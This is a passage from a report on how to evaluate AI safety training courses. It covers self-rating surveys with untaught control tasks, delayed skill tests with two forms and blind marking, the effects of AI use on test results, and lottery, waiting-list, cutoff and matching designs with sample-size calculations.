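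Some interviewees also admitted to answering carelessly, so Young and Kallemeyn looked again at the ratings and found that 28 percent of respondents had picked the same number for all six skills, both in the posttest and in the retrospective pretest. Among these teenagers, the retrospective pretest was 0.25 points higher than the ordinary one. Among everyone else, it was 0.17 points lower. The two differences had nearly canceled out in the overall average. Any program can count identical answers in the surveys it already has, though some of them may have been sincere.

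On this evidence, a retrospective pretest is worth adding to an ordinary one, but replacing the ordinary one with it is risky. Without the ordinary pretest, an evaluator can't tell whether participants revised their baseline ratings, or whether they revised them only for the skills the course taught.

### A survey for an AI safety course

The following survey applies these findings to a five-week technical course. It is a proposal, and no AI safety program has tested it. It asks about five tasks, and the course teaches the first three:

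1. Program a DQN agent that learns to balance a pole in a simulation.
2. Find the part of a small language model that copies repeated phrases, and show that the copying stops when you switch that part off.
3. Find the mistakes hidden in someone else's evaluation of a language model.
4. Program three computers to train one shared model without exchanging their data.
5. List the main duties that the European Union's AI Act places on the maker of a particular chatbot.

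For each task, participants answer the same question: "If you tried ten different tasks of this kind, with three hours for each and no AI assistant, how many would you complete?" The answer is a number from 0 to 10, which an examiner could check by setting some of the tasks. The question excludes AI assistants because current models can do much of this work, and participants who assumed they could use one would be rating a different skill.

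Tasks 4 and 5 are the untaught controls, and both sound like they might belong in an AI safety course. Task 4 involves programming, so the course could indirectly improve participants' skill at it. Task 5 has little in common with the taught exercises. Organizers should make sure no lecture, guest talk or assigned reading covers either task. They should try all five tasks on a few people outside the course to check that the wording is clear and that typical answers aren't close to 0 or 10.

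Participants fill in three forms, which list the tasks in the same mixed order and don't identify the controls:

- **Form 1**, after they have accepted their places but before the course starts, asks how many tasks they could complete now.
- **Form 2**, on the last day, asks the same question.
- **Form 3**, which organizers hand out only after collecting Form 2, asks how many they could have completed on the day before the course began.

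Form 3 should tell participants not to worry about matching their earlier answers, as Nimon and colleagues did. The managers in that study used paper forms and could have looked back at the posttest despite the envelopes, but an online survey can prevent this. Form 3 should also state clearly which date its questions refer to. Of the 30 teenagers Young and Kallemeyn interviewed, 28 said that answering about the present before the past was confusing or might confuse others. They wanted the order reversed, but participants who rate their past skill first might raise their present rating to show progress.

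The survey requires only 15 answers, which should help, since two-thirds of the teenagers complained that their survey was too long. Organizers also need a private code or an outside collector to match each person's forms.

### How to read the results

The table shows five patterns the average gains might follow. Each pair of numbers gives the ordinary gain first and the retrospective gain second.

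| Taught tasks | Untaught tasks | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| 3 and 3 | 0 and 0 | Participants feel more able at what the course taught, with no sign of general inflation |
| 3 and 3 | 2 and 2 | General inflation, or learning that spilled over |
| 1 and 3 | 0 and 0 | Standards rose for the taught tasks, or participants assumed that the course had helped |
| 3 and 4 | 0 and 1 | Participants talked down their past in general |
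| 0 and 0 | 0 and 0 | Little perceived learning, careless answers or no room on the scale |

The most encouraging result is a reported gain on only the taught tasks. But people given a mislabeled self-help tape could likewise report a gain only in the skill on the label, so the program still has to test participants on some of the tasks.

If the untaught tasks also show a gain, organizers should look at each one separately. An average gain of 2 points could mean that answers rose by 4 for the shared model and didn't change for the AI Act. That would suggest spillover from programming practice, or participants overestimating how far their new skills extend. If answers rose by 2 for both, general inflation is more likely, and up to 2 points of the gain on taught tasks may not come from teaching.

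The hardest result to interpret is a retrospective gain that exceeds the ordinary gain only on the taught tasks, because rising standards and an implicit theory of change both predict it. The managers who took a pretest and then used separate forms came close to this pattern. In retrospect, they rated their starting level lower than they had on the pretest, by 0.19 and 0.27 points on the two taught skills and by 0.10 on the untaught scale.

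The managers who took a pretest and then answered side by side lowered all three baselines by about the same amount: 0.21 and 0.24 points on the taught skills and 0.26 on the untaught scale. A course that never discussed involvement in work is unlikely to have raised anyone's standards for it, so a uniform drop like this is a reason to prefer the ordinary gain. (The contrast between the two groups of managers is small enough to be chance.)

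Before concluding from unchanged ratings that the course taught nothing, organizers should check how many participants gave the same number throughout and how many rated themselves near 10 at the start.

Small cohorts will often produce results that fall between these patterns. For a cohort of 26, the margin of error is about 0.8 points if the differences between participants' taught and untaught gains vary as much as the earlier calculation assumed for ARENA's gains. A half-point bias would then be hard to detect. Pooling results from four cohorts of that size, using the same five tasks, would halve the margin.

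## What would a delayed test of AI safety skills look like?

Even a well-designed survey shows only how skilled participants think they are. To find out what they can do, a program needs an objective test, and the timing of that test matters.

Someone who learns how a DQN agent works on Tuesday can often explain it on Friday but forget it by autumn. A test on the last day measures what participants can do while the material is fresh, but a funder who hopes they will do safety research needs to know how much they remember later.

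### How much do people forget?

Most of the evidence on retention after short professional courses comes from medicine. In *Helping Mothers Survive Bleeding After Birth*, Nelissen, Ersdal and colleagues (2015) tested 38 workers at a Tanzanian hospital before, immediately after and nine months after a short course on childbirth emergencies. The last column of the table is the gain remaining at nine months divided by the gain immediately after the course.

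| Average score | Before | Right after | Nine months later | Share of gain kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Written knowledge test | 70% | 77% | 72% | 29% |
| Simulated normal delivery | 43% | 51% | 49% | 75% |
| Simulated heavy bleeding | 39% | 51% | 50% | 92% |
| Compressing the uterus by hand | 19% | 43% | 48% | Over 100% |

These shares are rough because not everyone took every test, but a last-day exam would clearly have overstated what the workers knew. Their confidence stayed above its original level for three of five tasks, including managing heavy bleeding. Their simulated performance on heavy bleeding also held up, so their self-ratings were less misleading than the loss of knowledge alone suggests.

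Trainees can lose some of their gains within three months. *Retention of knowledge and skills after Emergency Obstetric Care training*, a study in several countries, reports that knowledge scores were 30.8 percent higher right after training than before it, but only 17.9 percent higher three months later. For practical skills, the improvement fell from 59.8 to 43.5 percent. Knowledge scores later in the year were no lower than at three months, perhaps because people used the skills at work or because the repeated tests refreshed their memory.

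Skills also fade at different rates. According to *Evidence for recency of practice standards for regulated health practitioners in Australia*, skill at emergency airway management declines four to six months after training, while skill at inserting dialysis catheters lasts more than a year. The review *The effectiveness of training in emergency obstetric care* cites a British randomized trial in which knowledge held up for a year and another trial in which it had faded by six months.

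Nobody knows how quickly people forget interpretability or reinforcement learning, so an AI safety program has to use its judgment to decide how long to wait before the test. Three months is reasonable because it is long enough for much of the early forgetting to happen and short enough that most participants will still answer email. ARENA 8.0 ended on June 26, so its test would have been in late September.

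By the time of a delayed test, some participants will have been using the skills at work. Schildt, Pohjola and colleagues (2026), in *Microsurgical skill decay in novices one year after training*, planned to exclude anyone who had practiced for more than an hour since the course. An AI safety program shouldn't exclude these people, because it is meant to get people to keep practicing. It should ask participants what they have worked on since the course, and report results separately for those who have hardly touched the subject.

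### Programs that already test participants

At least one AI safety program has given a final exam. The Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit, ran a summer course called ML Safety Scholars for about 100 students, mostly undergraduates. Woodside, the project manager, wrote in *ML Safety Scholars Summer 2022 Retrospective* that students "mostly" did well on the exam, but gave no scores. Woodside planned to follow up with a survey about what graduates were doing, not a second exam.

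Lens Academy includes recall exercises in its course on the risks of superintelligent AI. *Reflections on Lens Academy*, a participant's account, describes writing down everything they could remember from each chapter before looking back at it, and taking tests marked against explicit rubrics. These exercises probably help people remember, but they took place during the six-week course. No AI safety program seems to have published results from a test given weeks or months after its teaching ended.

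### Choosing the tasks

A test should sample what the course is meant to teach people to do. Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, offer a useful model from a neighboring field. To test how well 52 programmers had learned an unfamiliar Python library, they listed its seven core concepts and wrote questions on reading code, finding errors and explaining ideas. They left out code writing because small syntax errors would have affected the scores. They went through five versions of the quiz, checking that each question was related to the overall score, that none was far too easy or too hard, and that no question gave away the answer to another. They also registered their marking rubric before the experiment so they couldn't adjust it to suit the results.

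The test proposed below does the same for a five-week technical course like ARENA's. No program has tried it. Participants get 30 minutes for each task, and each task has two versions, Form A and Form B.

| Task | Form A | Form B |
|---|---|---|
| Find the fault in a program that should train a DQN agent to balance a pole | The program ignores the fact that an attempt ends when the pole falls | The program credits the action it rates highest, not the action the agent took |
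| Judge whether an evaluation supports its conclusion | "The new model is safer": it refused 46 of 50 harmful requests, and the old one refused 41 | "The new model is worse at hacking": it solved 12 of 40 exercises, and the old one solved 17 |
| Critique an interpretability claim | One part of a model is active whenever the model copies a name, so that part "does the copying" | One part is active whenever the model closes a bracket, so that part "tracks brackets" |

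The faulty programs run without crashing, so participants have to understand the method to see what is wrong. In Form A, the agent earns a point for every moment the pole stays up. If the program keeps counting future points after the pole has fallen, falling doesn't lower the total, and the agent doesn't learn to avoid it. A participant gets full marks for finding the faulty line, explaining why it prevents learning and proposing a way to check the repair.

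In a good answer to the interpretability task, the participant points out that a part of the model can be active during copying without causing it. The participant also proposes switching that part off to see whether the copying stops, and switching off other parts for comparison.

For the evaluation task in Form A, markers could use this rubric:

| Point | 2 marks | 1 mark | 0 marks |
|---|---|---|---|
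| Chance | Shows that a gap of 10 percentage points could be luck with 50 requests per model | Says only that the sample is small | Doesn't mention it |
| Harmless requests | Explains that a model that refused everything would get a perfect score | Asks for more kinds of request without saying why | Doesn't mention them |
| Conclusion | States what the result does support | Rejects the result entirely | Accepts "safer" |

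The margin of error for the gap is about 13 points. The instructions should limit participants to three objections. Otherwise, someone could list every criticism of evaluations they know and earn marks for the two that apply.

### Why the test needs two forms

People do better on questions they have seen before. In *Does pre-testing promote better retention than post-testing?*, some learners took a quiz before reading a text about DNA, and others read the text twice. A week later, the quizzed learners scored 60 percent on the quiz questions, compared with 53 percent for those who read the text twice. Both groups scored 37 percent on questions that neither had seen. If a program used the same test before and after its course, it could mistake this effect for better teaching.

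Two forms are never exactly equally hard, so half of the participants, chosen at random, should take Form A first and the other half Form B. If everyone's skill improves by 20 points out of 100 but Form B is 6 points harder, those who start with A appear to gain 14 points and those who start with B appear to gain 26. The average of the two groups is 20, the true improvement. If more people drop out of one group, the program should still weight the two groups' averages equally.

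The simplest schedule is one form before the course and the other three months after it. Adding a last-day test would show how much participants forgot, but it would need a third form, and taking it would affect how much they remember later. In the DNA experiment, learners who took a quiz after reading did better a week later, even on questions that weren't in the quiz (effect size 0.36). If a program wants that benefit, the last-day test becomes part of the teaching, and every cohort should take it.

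### Marking the answers

Markers who know an answer comes from the end of a course may expect it to be better. Someone outside the teaching team should therefore remove names and dates, wait until the delayed tests are in, and shuffle the early and late answers together. The two assessors in Tanzania watched videos without knowing when the workers had been filmed.

Two people should mark every answer separately so the program can check whether they interpret the rubric the same way. For example, they could each mark the same 20 answers to the training-loop task, deciding only whether the participant found the fault.

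| | Marker 2: found | Marker 2: not found |
|---|---|---|
| **Marker 1: found** | 9 | 3 |
| **Marker 1: not found** | 1 | 7 |

They agree on 9 + 7 = 16 of the 20 answers, or 80 percent. But they would sometimes agree by luck. Marker 1 says "found" 60 percent of the time and Marker 2 says it 50 percent of the time, so if they were guessing at those rates, they would agree on 0.6 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 50 percent. Cohen's kappa, a standard measure of agreement, removes the luck:

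kappa = (actual agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement) = (0.80 − 0.50) ÷ (1 − 0.50) = 0.60

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. At 0.60, the markers should discuss the four answers they disagreed on, rewrite the rubric where it was unclear, and mark a new batch. They should do this on pilot answers, before they see any from the course.

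Kappa can mislead when a task is too easy. If two markers grade 20 answers, and both mark 18 as "found" while each marks one more that the other doesn't, they agree 90 percent of the time. Yet kappa is slightly below zero, because two people who nearly always say "found" would agree about that often by chance.

For scores with more than two levels, Krippendorff's alpha is a better choice because it can count a disagreement between 1 and 2 as smaller than one between 0 and 2. In *Your Programming Students' Cognition with ChatGPT*, Bergh and Vassar (2026) had three markers score open-ended answers from 0 to 2 and reached an alpha of 0.94. Close agreement is therefore possible, at least on short answers about a known piece of code.

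### What could go wrong

A delayed test has to be given under the same conditions as the first test. Schildt and colleagues retested 25 medical students a year after an eight-hour course in stitching under a microscope. The students had kept about 76 percent of their improvement in speed and 68 percent of their reduction in errors. After a five-minute break they tried again, and their speed returned to what it had been just after the course. They had been allowed to warm up before the earlier tests but not before the one-year retest, so some of the apparent forgetting may have been rustiness. A delayed test for programmers should start with the same short warm-up exercise as the first test.

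Instructors who know the questions may teach the answers, even without meaning to. Someone else should write the test, as in the Harvard physics experiment described earlier, and the course team should see only the list of skills it covers. Programs also need to keep the test forms private, since participants talk to future applicants and anything posted online may end up in an AI model's training data.

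A test that is too easy has the same ceiling problem as ARENA's question about building a transformer. *Designing AI-resistant technical evaluations* (Hume) describes a hiring test for engineers at the AI company Anthropic that had enough depth to keep even strong candidates from finishing. The test also avoided problems that depend on a single insight, because scores on them are partly luck. The training-loop task depends on a single insight, so a full test should include several smaller faults.

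Participants who miss the delayed test can bias its results. Of the 30 students on the microsurgery course, five missed the retest, all from the group that had learned only from videos. Schildt and colleagues found that these five had scored much like the others just after the course, but a comparison with only five people could miss a large difference. In Tanzania, only 61 percent of participants took the skills test at nine months.

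Payment may help get participants to take a delayed test. ML Safety Scholars withheld graduates' final stipend until they confirmed that they had filled in an anonymous survey, and every graduate did. A program that pays its participants could hold back a small part of the money until they take the test. This wouldn't make them try hard, so the program should also tell them that they will get their marked answers back.

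### Should participants be allowed to use AI?

A coding agent could probably finish all three tasks above in minutes. If participants take the test at home, their scores may reflect the agent's skill rather than their own.

Rismanchian, Uzun and colleagues (2026), in *Faster Completion, Less Learning*, show how misleading an unsupervised test can be. On mathematics placement tests at American colleges, they compared word problems, which students can paste into a chatbot, with graph problems, which are harder to give to one. Over the eleven quarters after ChatGPT appeared, the odds of a correct answer to a word problem, relative to a graph problem, fell by 25 percent on supervised tests and rose by 85 percent on unsupervised ones. If 60 percent of students used to get a question right, these changes would mean that about 53 percent now do so with supervision and 74 percent without. A college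 that looked only at the unsupervised results would have concluded that its students were improving. The study is observational and the supervised estimate is imprecise (the fall could be anywhere from 2 to 44 percent), but it is hard to think of a cause other than AI that would push the two results in opposite directions.

Supervision matters even for committed students. Woodside suspected 19 of the ML Safety Scholars of plagiarism, months before ChatGPT came out, and had not expected it from people so involved in the field.

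Good work done with AI is also weak evidence of what someone can do alone. Bergh and Vassar had 55 computer science students write short programs with either ChatGPT or an ordinary web search. The ChatGPT group scored 89 percent on the programs and the search group 69 percent. Two days later, without their code, the ChatGPT group scored 39 percent on questions about the work and the search group 52 percent. Some questions were about details of the student's own program, which people remember less well if they didn't write it, so the gap may overstate the difference in skill. *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (Wu, Belem and Fu, 2026) similarly found that predictions based on people's results on logic puzzles with AI help overestimated how well they did without it.

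Trials reviewed in Fan (2026), *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation*, conflict on whether using AI during a course reduces learning. In one, people who had studied with a chatbot scored 11 percentage points lower on a surprise test 45 days later. In another, access to an assistant raised unaided scores by 0.27 standard deviations, and most of that gain remained after a week. People who asked for explanations tended to keep their gains, and people who had the assistant write text for them tended to lose them, but they chose how to use it, so the type of use may not have caused the difference. A program could use a delayed test to find out whether participants in its own course keep their gains.

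Researchers now use AI all day, so a test that bans it may reward skills nobody needs. Hume resisted a ban for this reason and let candidates use any tools they liked. But Claude Opus 4 beat almost all human candidates within the time limit, and Claude Opus 4.5 matched the best of them in two hours. Hume eventually replaced the realistic task with unusual puzzles that Opus 4.5 couldn't solve, and regretted the loss of realism. Models have improved a great deal since, and few training programs could keep rewriting a test to stay ahead of them.

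A program could instead allow tools and score judgment. For example, it could give participants an AI agent's report of eight findings about a model's safety, three of them unsupported by the data. Participants would have two hours to decide which findings they would act on, using any tools they like, and would then defend their decisions in a ten-minute conversation.

| | Supervised, without AI | Realistic, with AI |
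|---|---|---|
| Measures | What participants can do alone | How well they direct and check an agent |
| Example | Find the fault in a training loop | Decide which of an agent's findings to trust |
| Main weakness | May test skills that agents have taken over | Scores rise when the agent gets better |
| Extra check needed | Someone to supervise | The agent's score when it works alone |

The agent's own score matters because the tools change quickly. Suppose participants correctly judge five of the eight findings in May and seven in September. If the agent working alone got four in May and seven in September, the participants added one correct judgment in May and none in September. Using the same version of the agent in both tests would help, but its maker may have withdrawn it by September.

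The supervised test is the better main measure of what a course taught, because its result doesn't depend on which model came out over the summer. It also covers skills people need to supervise AI. In Shen and Tamkin's experiment, programmers who had learned the library with an AI assistant averaged 50 percent on the quiz, compared with 67 percent for those who had learned without one. According to Anthropic's summary, the gap was widest on questions about finding errors. ARENA 8.0's participants came from at least five countries, so most of them would have to be supervised by video call with a shared screen. The realistic task is worth adding if the program has the resources.

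### A memo test for governance courses

Courses on AI policy can use the same design with a different task. The task could involve a fictional country's draft law requiring AI developers to report serious incidents to a regulator within 72 hours. Participants would get a folder of five short documents and have 90 minutes to write, without AI, a one-page memo advising a minister whether to support, amend or oppose the draft.

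The folder contains two problems for them to find. The draft never defines "serious incident," and a budget document shows that the regulator has four employees. Two markers award up to 2 marks for each of these:

- noticing that the key term has no definition, and proposing one
- noticing that the regulator can't handle the reports, and suggesting a remedy
- using the documents accurately
- answering the best objection to the recommendation
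- recommending something the minister has the power to do

Form B could concern a law on testing models before release. It would have the same structure: the law would leave a term undefined, so that it's unclear which models are covered, and the agency would be a laboratory that can't do its job because it has no access to the models. At least one of the markers should have worked in government, since people who have only taught policy may reward detail that a minister wouldn't read. Markers shouldn't give credit for style, because that would favor people who wrote well before the course.

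Introductory courses could test whether participants can explain to a skeptical stranger why alignment, the problem of making AI systems do what people intend, is hard. The participant would then answer an objection. Lens Academy was founded partly because newcomers to AI safety often can't give this explanation. The rubric should reward stating the argument accurately, whether or not the participant believes it, so that the test doesn't measure agreement with the teachers.

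### What a test would miss

Doing well on a test doesn't guarantee doing well at work. Nelissen and colleagues cite a study in which training improved staff's performance in simulated newborn resuscitation but not their practice with real newborns. A three-hour test also can't measure whether someone will stay motivated through a year of failed experiments, or whether they met a future collaborator. When asked for the most valuable thing they had gained, ARENA 8.0's participants mentioned skills and knowledge 18 times and personal connections, the second most common answer, 12 times.

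Research taste is the hardest skill to test, since it may take years to find out whether a direction was worth pursuing. A program could describe ten experiments that other groups have finished but not published, and ask participants to predict which ones found an effect. This would test only part of research taste, because an experiment can produce a clear result that doesn't matter.

Mentors see far more of a person's work than any test covers, but their ratings have the problems described earlier for MATS, where mentors barely distinguished between skills. Ratings would be more useful if mentors answered narrower questions at the start and end of a project, such as how often they had to correct the design of an experiment. A second researcher could also rate a fellow's written work without knowing who wrote it or when.

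Research output is what the programs ultimately want, but a paper reflects the mentor's idea, the co-authors and the computing budget as well as the participant's skill, and it usually appears too late to help with the next cohort. AI makes papers even harder to interpret. In *When the Scaffold Stays On*, a study of 10,419 competitive programmers, Yao (2026) points out that someone who uses AI in place of practice can produce the same work as someone who uses it to practice better, even though their skills differ. In Yao's data, supervised contests that prohibit AI appeared to reveal this difference.

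People's careers depend on motivation and contacts as well as skill. BlueDot counted how many participants in its 2022 alignment course were working on AI safety at the start and how many were later. A program could collect such records alongside a delayed test. If participants got jobs but their test scores hadn't improved, the program may have helped them mainly through selection, contacts or reputation.

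## How can a program estimate what would have happened without it?

A delayed test can show that participants know more in September than they did in May, but they might have learned some of the material without the program. The cheapest way to estimate how much is to ask them.

ARENA asked its 8.0 cohort how long they would have needed to learn each topic to the same level on their own. The average answers were 2.6 weeks for neural networks, 2.4 for interpretability, 3.3 for reinforcement learning and 1.3 for evaluations. These add up to about 9.6 weeks of self-study, compared with four weeks of teaching. TARA asked its participants how likely they would have been to complete the ARENA curriculum on their own. The average answer was 41.8 percent, and 9 of the 19 respondents put their chances at 30 percent or lower.

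Participants can answer ARENA's question with a number of weeks only if they would eventually have finished without the course. One participant told ARENA that the main benefit wasn't faster learning, but that the course "provided the structure and motivation for it to actually happen." The accurate answer for that person might be "never," which can't be included in an average number of weeks.

Both programs ask for a forecast about something nobody will ever observe. A weather forecaster who gives a 40 percent chance of rain can check, over many such days, whether it rained on about 40 percent of them, but TARA's graduates have no way to check whether they would have finished alone. They may overestimate their need for the program because they gave up 14 Saturdays for it, or underestimate that need because the material looks easy now that they know it.

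These errors can change how cost-effective a program appears. TARA cost A$18,880. If the 41.8 percent estimate is right, about 8 of the 19 graduates would have finished anyway, and TARA produced 11 extra completions at about A$1,700 each. If the true figure is 70 percent, it produced fewer than 6, at about A$3,300 each.

ARENA participants' estimates for the interpretability week have also fallen, and it is unclear why. Participants judged the week equivalent to 3.5 weeks of self-study in the 6.0 cohort, 3.2 in 7.0 and 2.4 in 8.0, even though ARENA had added new material to it. AI assistants may have made self-study faster, or the 8.0 participants may have been thinking only of the material they got through.

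Vague answer options make the problem worse. In MATS's 2024 alumni survey, 78 percent said their publication "possibly" or "probably" would not have happened without the program. Someone who thought there was a 10 percent chance that their publication depended on the program could reasonably choose "possibly."

A program could check these forecasts by asking every applicant, before announcing its decisions, how likely they are to finish the material by a certain date without a place, and then following up with those it rejected. If the rejected applicants gave an average likelihood of 40 percent but only 15 percent finished, the accepted applicants probably also overestimated how likely they were to finish alone.

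### Why rejected applicants are a poor comparison

ARENA 8.0 had 571 applicants. After a coding test and interviews, ARENA selected 35 people, of whom 8 couldn't attend and 27 started. (Its summary gives the number of offers as 30.) More than 530 other people applied but didn't take the course, and they seem like a ready-made comparison group.

ARENA selected participants for technical aptitude and a strong interest in AI safety, both of which would help someone learn without a course. If participants averaged 70 on a test in September and rejected applicants averaged 45, part of the 25-point gap would already have existed in March. Subtracting each person's starting score would remove that part, but stronger applicants may also learn faster on their own.

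Rejected applicants may also join another program. Eight of the 26 people who finished ARENA 8.0 came from AI safety jobs or fellowships, including some who had recently completed another program. If half of the comparison group takes a similar course elsewhere, the two groups could have similar scores even if both courses are excellent.

An applicant choosing between ARENA and their next-best option would want to compare participants' outcomes with those of rejected applicants. A funder also needs to know whether a rejected applicant who took a place on another course displaced someone else. Evaluators should therefore record what everyone in the comparison cohort did instead of ARENA.

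Four designs deal with the problem of selection in different ways.

| Design | Comparison cohort | Key assumption | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lottery | Near-equal applicants who lose a draw | Both groups stay in the study | Applies only to the applicants in the draw |
| Randomized waiting list | People who get a later place | Waiting doesn't change how much people study | Ends when the second group starts |
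| Admission cutoff | Applicants just below the line | Only admission changes at the line | Needs many more people |
| Matched non-participants | Similar people with the same starting scores | Both groups would have improved equally | Can't rule out differences in motivation |

### Drawing lots among near-equal applicants

Selective programs usually have some applicants they clearly want and a larger group they find hard to choose between. ARENA could admit its 15 favorites outright and fill another 15 places by lottery from the next 30. The lottery's winners and losers would differ only by chance, so if their later test scores differed by more than chance would explain, the program could attribute the difference to winning a place.

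The result wouldn't necessarily apply to the 15 favorites, who might learn more from the course or need it less. But a funder deciding whether to pay for extra places should care most about borderline applicants, because they would fill those places.

Some applicants who win a place won't attend. Dropping them from the analysis would bias the comparison, because the evaluator can't tell which losers would also have stayed away. The evaluator can instead compare everyone who won with everyone who lost, then divide the difference by the share of winners who attended. If winning raises the average score by 8 points and 80 percent of winners attend, the effect on those who attend is 8 ÷ 0.8 = 10 points. This assumes that winning a place doesn't affect people who don't use it and that no losers get in. Confirming before the draw that applicants are free to attend avoids much of the problem.

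One university has shown that a selective program can hold a lottery without turning away its top applicants. *STEM Summer Programs for Underrepresented Youth Increase STEM Degrees* (Cohodes, Ho and Robles, 2022) studies three summer programs at an elite technical university in the United States. Each year, staff narrowed more than 2,000 high school applicants to between 600 and 750 and ranked them. A lottery generally assigned the highest-ranked students to a six-week program, a one-week program or an online one, so they all got a place. The rest were assigned by lottery to the online program or no program.

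Among students with no program, 52 percent earned a degree in science, technology, engineering or mathematics within six years. The six-week and one-week programs each raised this to 64 percent. The researchers had to link two separate draws to get these estimates, using the online program because it was the only option included in both. This method works if a program's effect doesn't depend on how highly staff rated the student, and they found little sign that it did.

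Many students in the control group attended other summer programs. In the first long survey after the summer, 65 percent of the control group responded, compared with 85 to 90 percent of those offered a place. Cohodes and colleagues could still rely on their main results because college records covered nearly everyone.

They concluded that the programs worked mainly by helping students apply to better colleges. Study skills improved only a little. An AI safety program could likewise affect careers without teaching much, so a trial should measure skills and careers separately.

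### Using a randomized waiting list

With a waiting list, everyone gets a place, and a random draw determines when they start. Conway and Ross used this design for their study skills program, and the British government used it in 2025 for a five-day course that prepares civil servants to teach evaluation methods. The Evaluation Task Force's *Evaluation Academy 2025* (2025) reports that staff randomly assigned 63 people to the July course and 55 to wait until November.

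The course raised confidence in teaching and explaining evaluation by 0.84 points on a 5-point scale, an effect size of 0.92. On a 27-question knowledge test, the course group scored only 3 percentage points higher than the waiting group, an effect size of 0.22 that wasn't statistically significant.

Despite this gap, the participants' new confidence may have been justified, because the course was meant to build confidence in teaching and they were experienced evaluators who already got about two-thirds of the knowledge questions right. But the trial shows that a large rise in confidence, even one that the course caused, is weak evidence of how much knowledge people gained.

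The test conditions also differed. The course group answered in silence with an invigilator in the room, while the waiting group answered online in their own time, up to 28 days later. Anyone in the waiting group who looked up an answer would have made the course seem less effective. The Evaluation Task Force recommends making the conditions more similar in future.

All but 4 of the 118 people completed the final survey. Promising people a place probably raises the response rate, since those still waiting for a course have a reason to stay on good terms with the organizers.

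For ARENA, the main difficulty would be timing. The waiting group couldn't start its own course until after the delayed test in late September. Once it started, the two groups could no longer be compared to measure the course's effect on careers two years later. People who know they have a place in October may also put off studying until then, which would make the course look better than it is. Others might prepare harder, which would make it look worse.

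### Comparing applicants on either side of a cutoff

A program that won't admit applicants at random can use a regression discontinuity design, which compares applicants just above and just below its admission cutoff. Suppose ARENA admitted everyone who scored at least 80 on its coding test. Applicants who scored 79 and 81 would be almost equally good, but only those who scored 81 would take the course. On a graph of September test scores against coding scores, the line should rise smoothly up to 79 and then jump. The size of the jump is the effect of the course.

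The design fails if staff can raise a favored applicant's score above the cutoff, or if something else changes at the same score, such as if everyone who just missed the cutoff is recommended to another program. Because ARENA also interviews applicants, it would have to combine the coding test and the interview into one score, record it before making any decisions, and stick to it. The result would apply only to applicants near the cutoff, as with a lottery among borderline applicants.

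### Matching participants with people who didn't take part

The last option is to find non-participants with similar backgrounds and starting scores, test both groups before and after, and compare their gains. Economists call this difference in differences. If participants go from 40 to 65 and the matched group goes from 40 to 50, the estimated effect is:

(65 − 40) − (50 − 40) = 15 points

The calculation is right only if participants would also have gained 10 points without the course, which is doubtful for a full-time program. Even without the course, someone who has cleared five weeks to study AI safety would probably have studied more than someone with the same score who hadn't, and matching on test scores will not reveal this difference.

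Testing both groups twice before the course gives a partial check. ARENA's applicants took the coding test in March and April. If future participants were already improving faster than the matched group before the course began, the estimate of 15 points is too high.

Admission test scores are a bad baseline for measuring gains. Some applicants get in partly because they were lucky on the test, and they will tend to score lower next time even if their skill hasn't changed, while rejected applicants who were unlucky will tend to score higher. Using these scores would therefore make the course look less effective than it is. The program should instead get its baseline by giving admitted and rejected applicants a new test after admissions decisions.

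### How many people does a trial need?

A small trial can easily miss a real effect. Researchers usually want an 80 percent chance of detecting the effect if it exists (the trial's power), and at most a 5 percent chance of a false alarm in either direction if it doesn't. For two equal groups, the smallest effect that meets both conditions is:

smallest detectable effect = 2.8 × √(2 ÷ people per group) × √(1 − r²)

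The result is an effect size. The 2.8 is the sum of 1.96, for the 5 percent limit, and 0.84, for the 80 percent chance. The r is the correlation between a test given before the course and the outcome test. Without the earlier test, r is 0 and the last term disappears.

With 30 people in each group and no earlier test, the smallest detectable effect is 2.8 × √(2 ÷ 30) = 0.72 standard deviations. If scores on an earlier test have a correlation of 0.7 with final scores, they explain about half the variation in final scores, which lowers the smallest detectable effect to 0.72 × √(1 − 0.49) = 0.52 standard deviations.

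| People per group | No earlier test | Earlier test, correlation 0.7 |
|---|---|---|
| 15 | 1.02 | 0.73 |
| 30 | 0.72 | 0.52 |
| 60 | 0.51 | 0.37 |
| 120 (four cohorts of 30) | 0.36 | 0.26 |

The earlier test is a bargain, since it improves precision about as much as doubling the number of people.

Whether 0.52 is good enough depends on what the comparison cohort does. One cohort of 30 with an earlier test could detect the average effect of 0.63 that Arthur and colleagues found for workplace training. But ARENA's applicants are motivated and can study the same subjects alone or take another course. If the comparison cohort learned half as much as participants, the effect would shrink from 0.63 to about 0.3, and the trial would need four cohorts.

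The lottery described above would be even slower. With 15 winners and 15 losers per cohort, it would take two cohorts to reach 30 people in each group and eight to reach 120. Dropouts and absences reduce the precision further. In ARENA 8.0, 27 of the 35 people selected (77 percent) attended. At that rate, if the smallest effect a trial can detect from winning a place is 0.52, the smallest it can detect from attending is 0.67.

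A cutoff design, which admits only people who score above a set line, needs several times as many people as a randomized trial. Admission and high scores are closely correlated, which makes their effects hard to separate. If ρ is the correlation between admission and score, the design needs 1 ÷ (1 − ρ²) times as many people. Development Impact, a World Bank blog, gives this multiplier as 2.75 when scores follow a bell curve around the cutoff and 4 when they are evenly spread. The US education report *Statistical Power for Regression Discontinuity Designs in Education Evaluations* also concludes that three to four times the sample is typical.

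Those figures may be optimistic, because they count applicants far from the admission cutoff. Including those applicants requires an assumption about the shape of the relationship between admission scores and later skill. A cautious evaluator would use only applicants near the cutoff. *Statistical Power for Regression Discontinuity Designs in Education*, a working paper that took this approach with data from four education studies, found that the design needed between 9 and 17 times as many students or schools as a randomized trial.

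A cutoff study would therefore need 165 to 240 people by the first method, or 540 to 1,020 by the second, to match a randomized trial with 60. ARENA's 571 applicants would probably not be enough, because only 27 started the course and most of the others were likely far from the cutoff.

### Tracking the alumni of AI Safety Camp

The most serious attempt to estimate what would have happened without an AI safety program used none of these designs. AI Safety Camp puts newcomers into small teams that work on a research project under a mentor. Its organizers commissioned an assessment from the consultancy Arb Research, where Holton and Yagudin tried to estimate how many people became AI safety researchers because of the camp.

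They began with a survey, but only 24 of the 249 participants replied, about 10 percent. Four of them said the camp had been pivotal in getting them to start work in alignment research. That is 17 percent of those who replied, but only 1.6 percent of all participants if the camp wasn't pivotal for anyone else.

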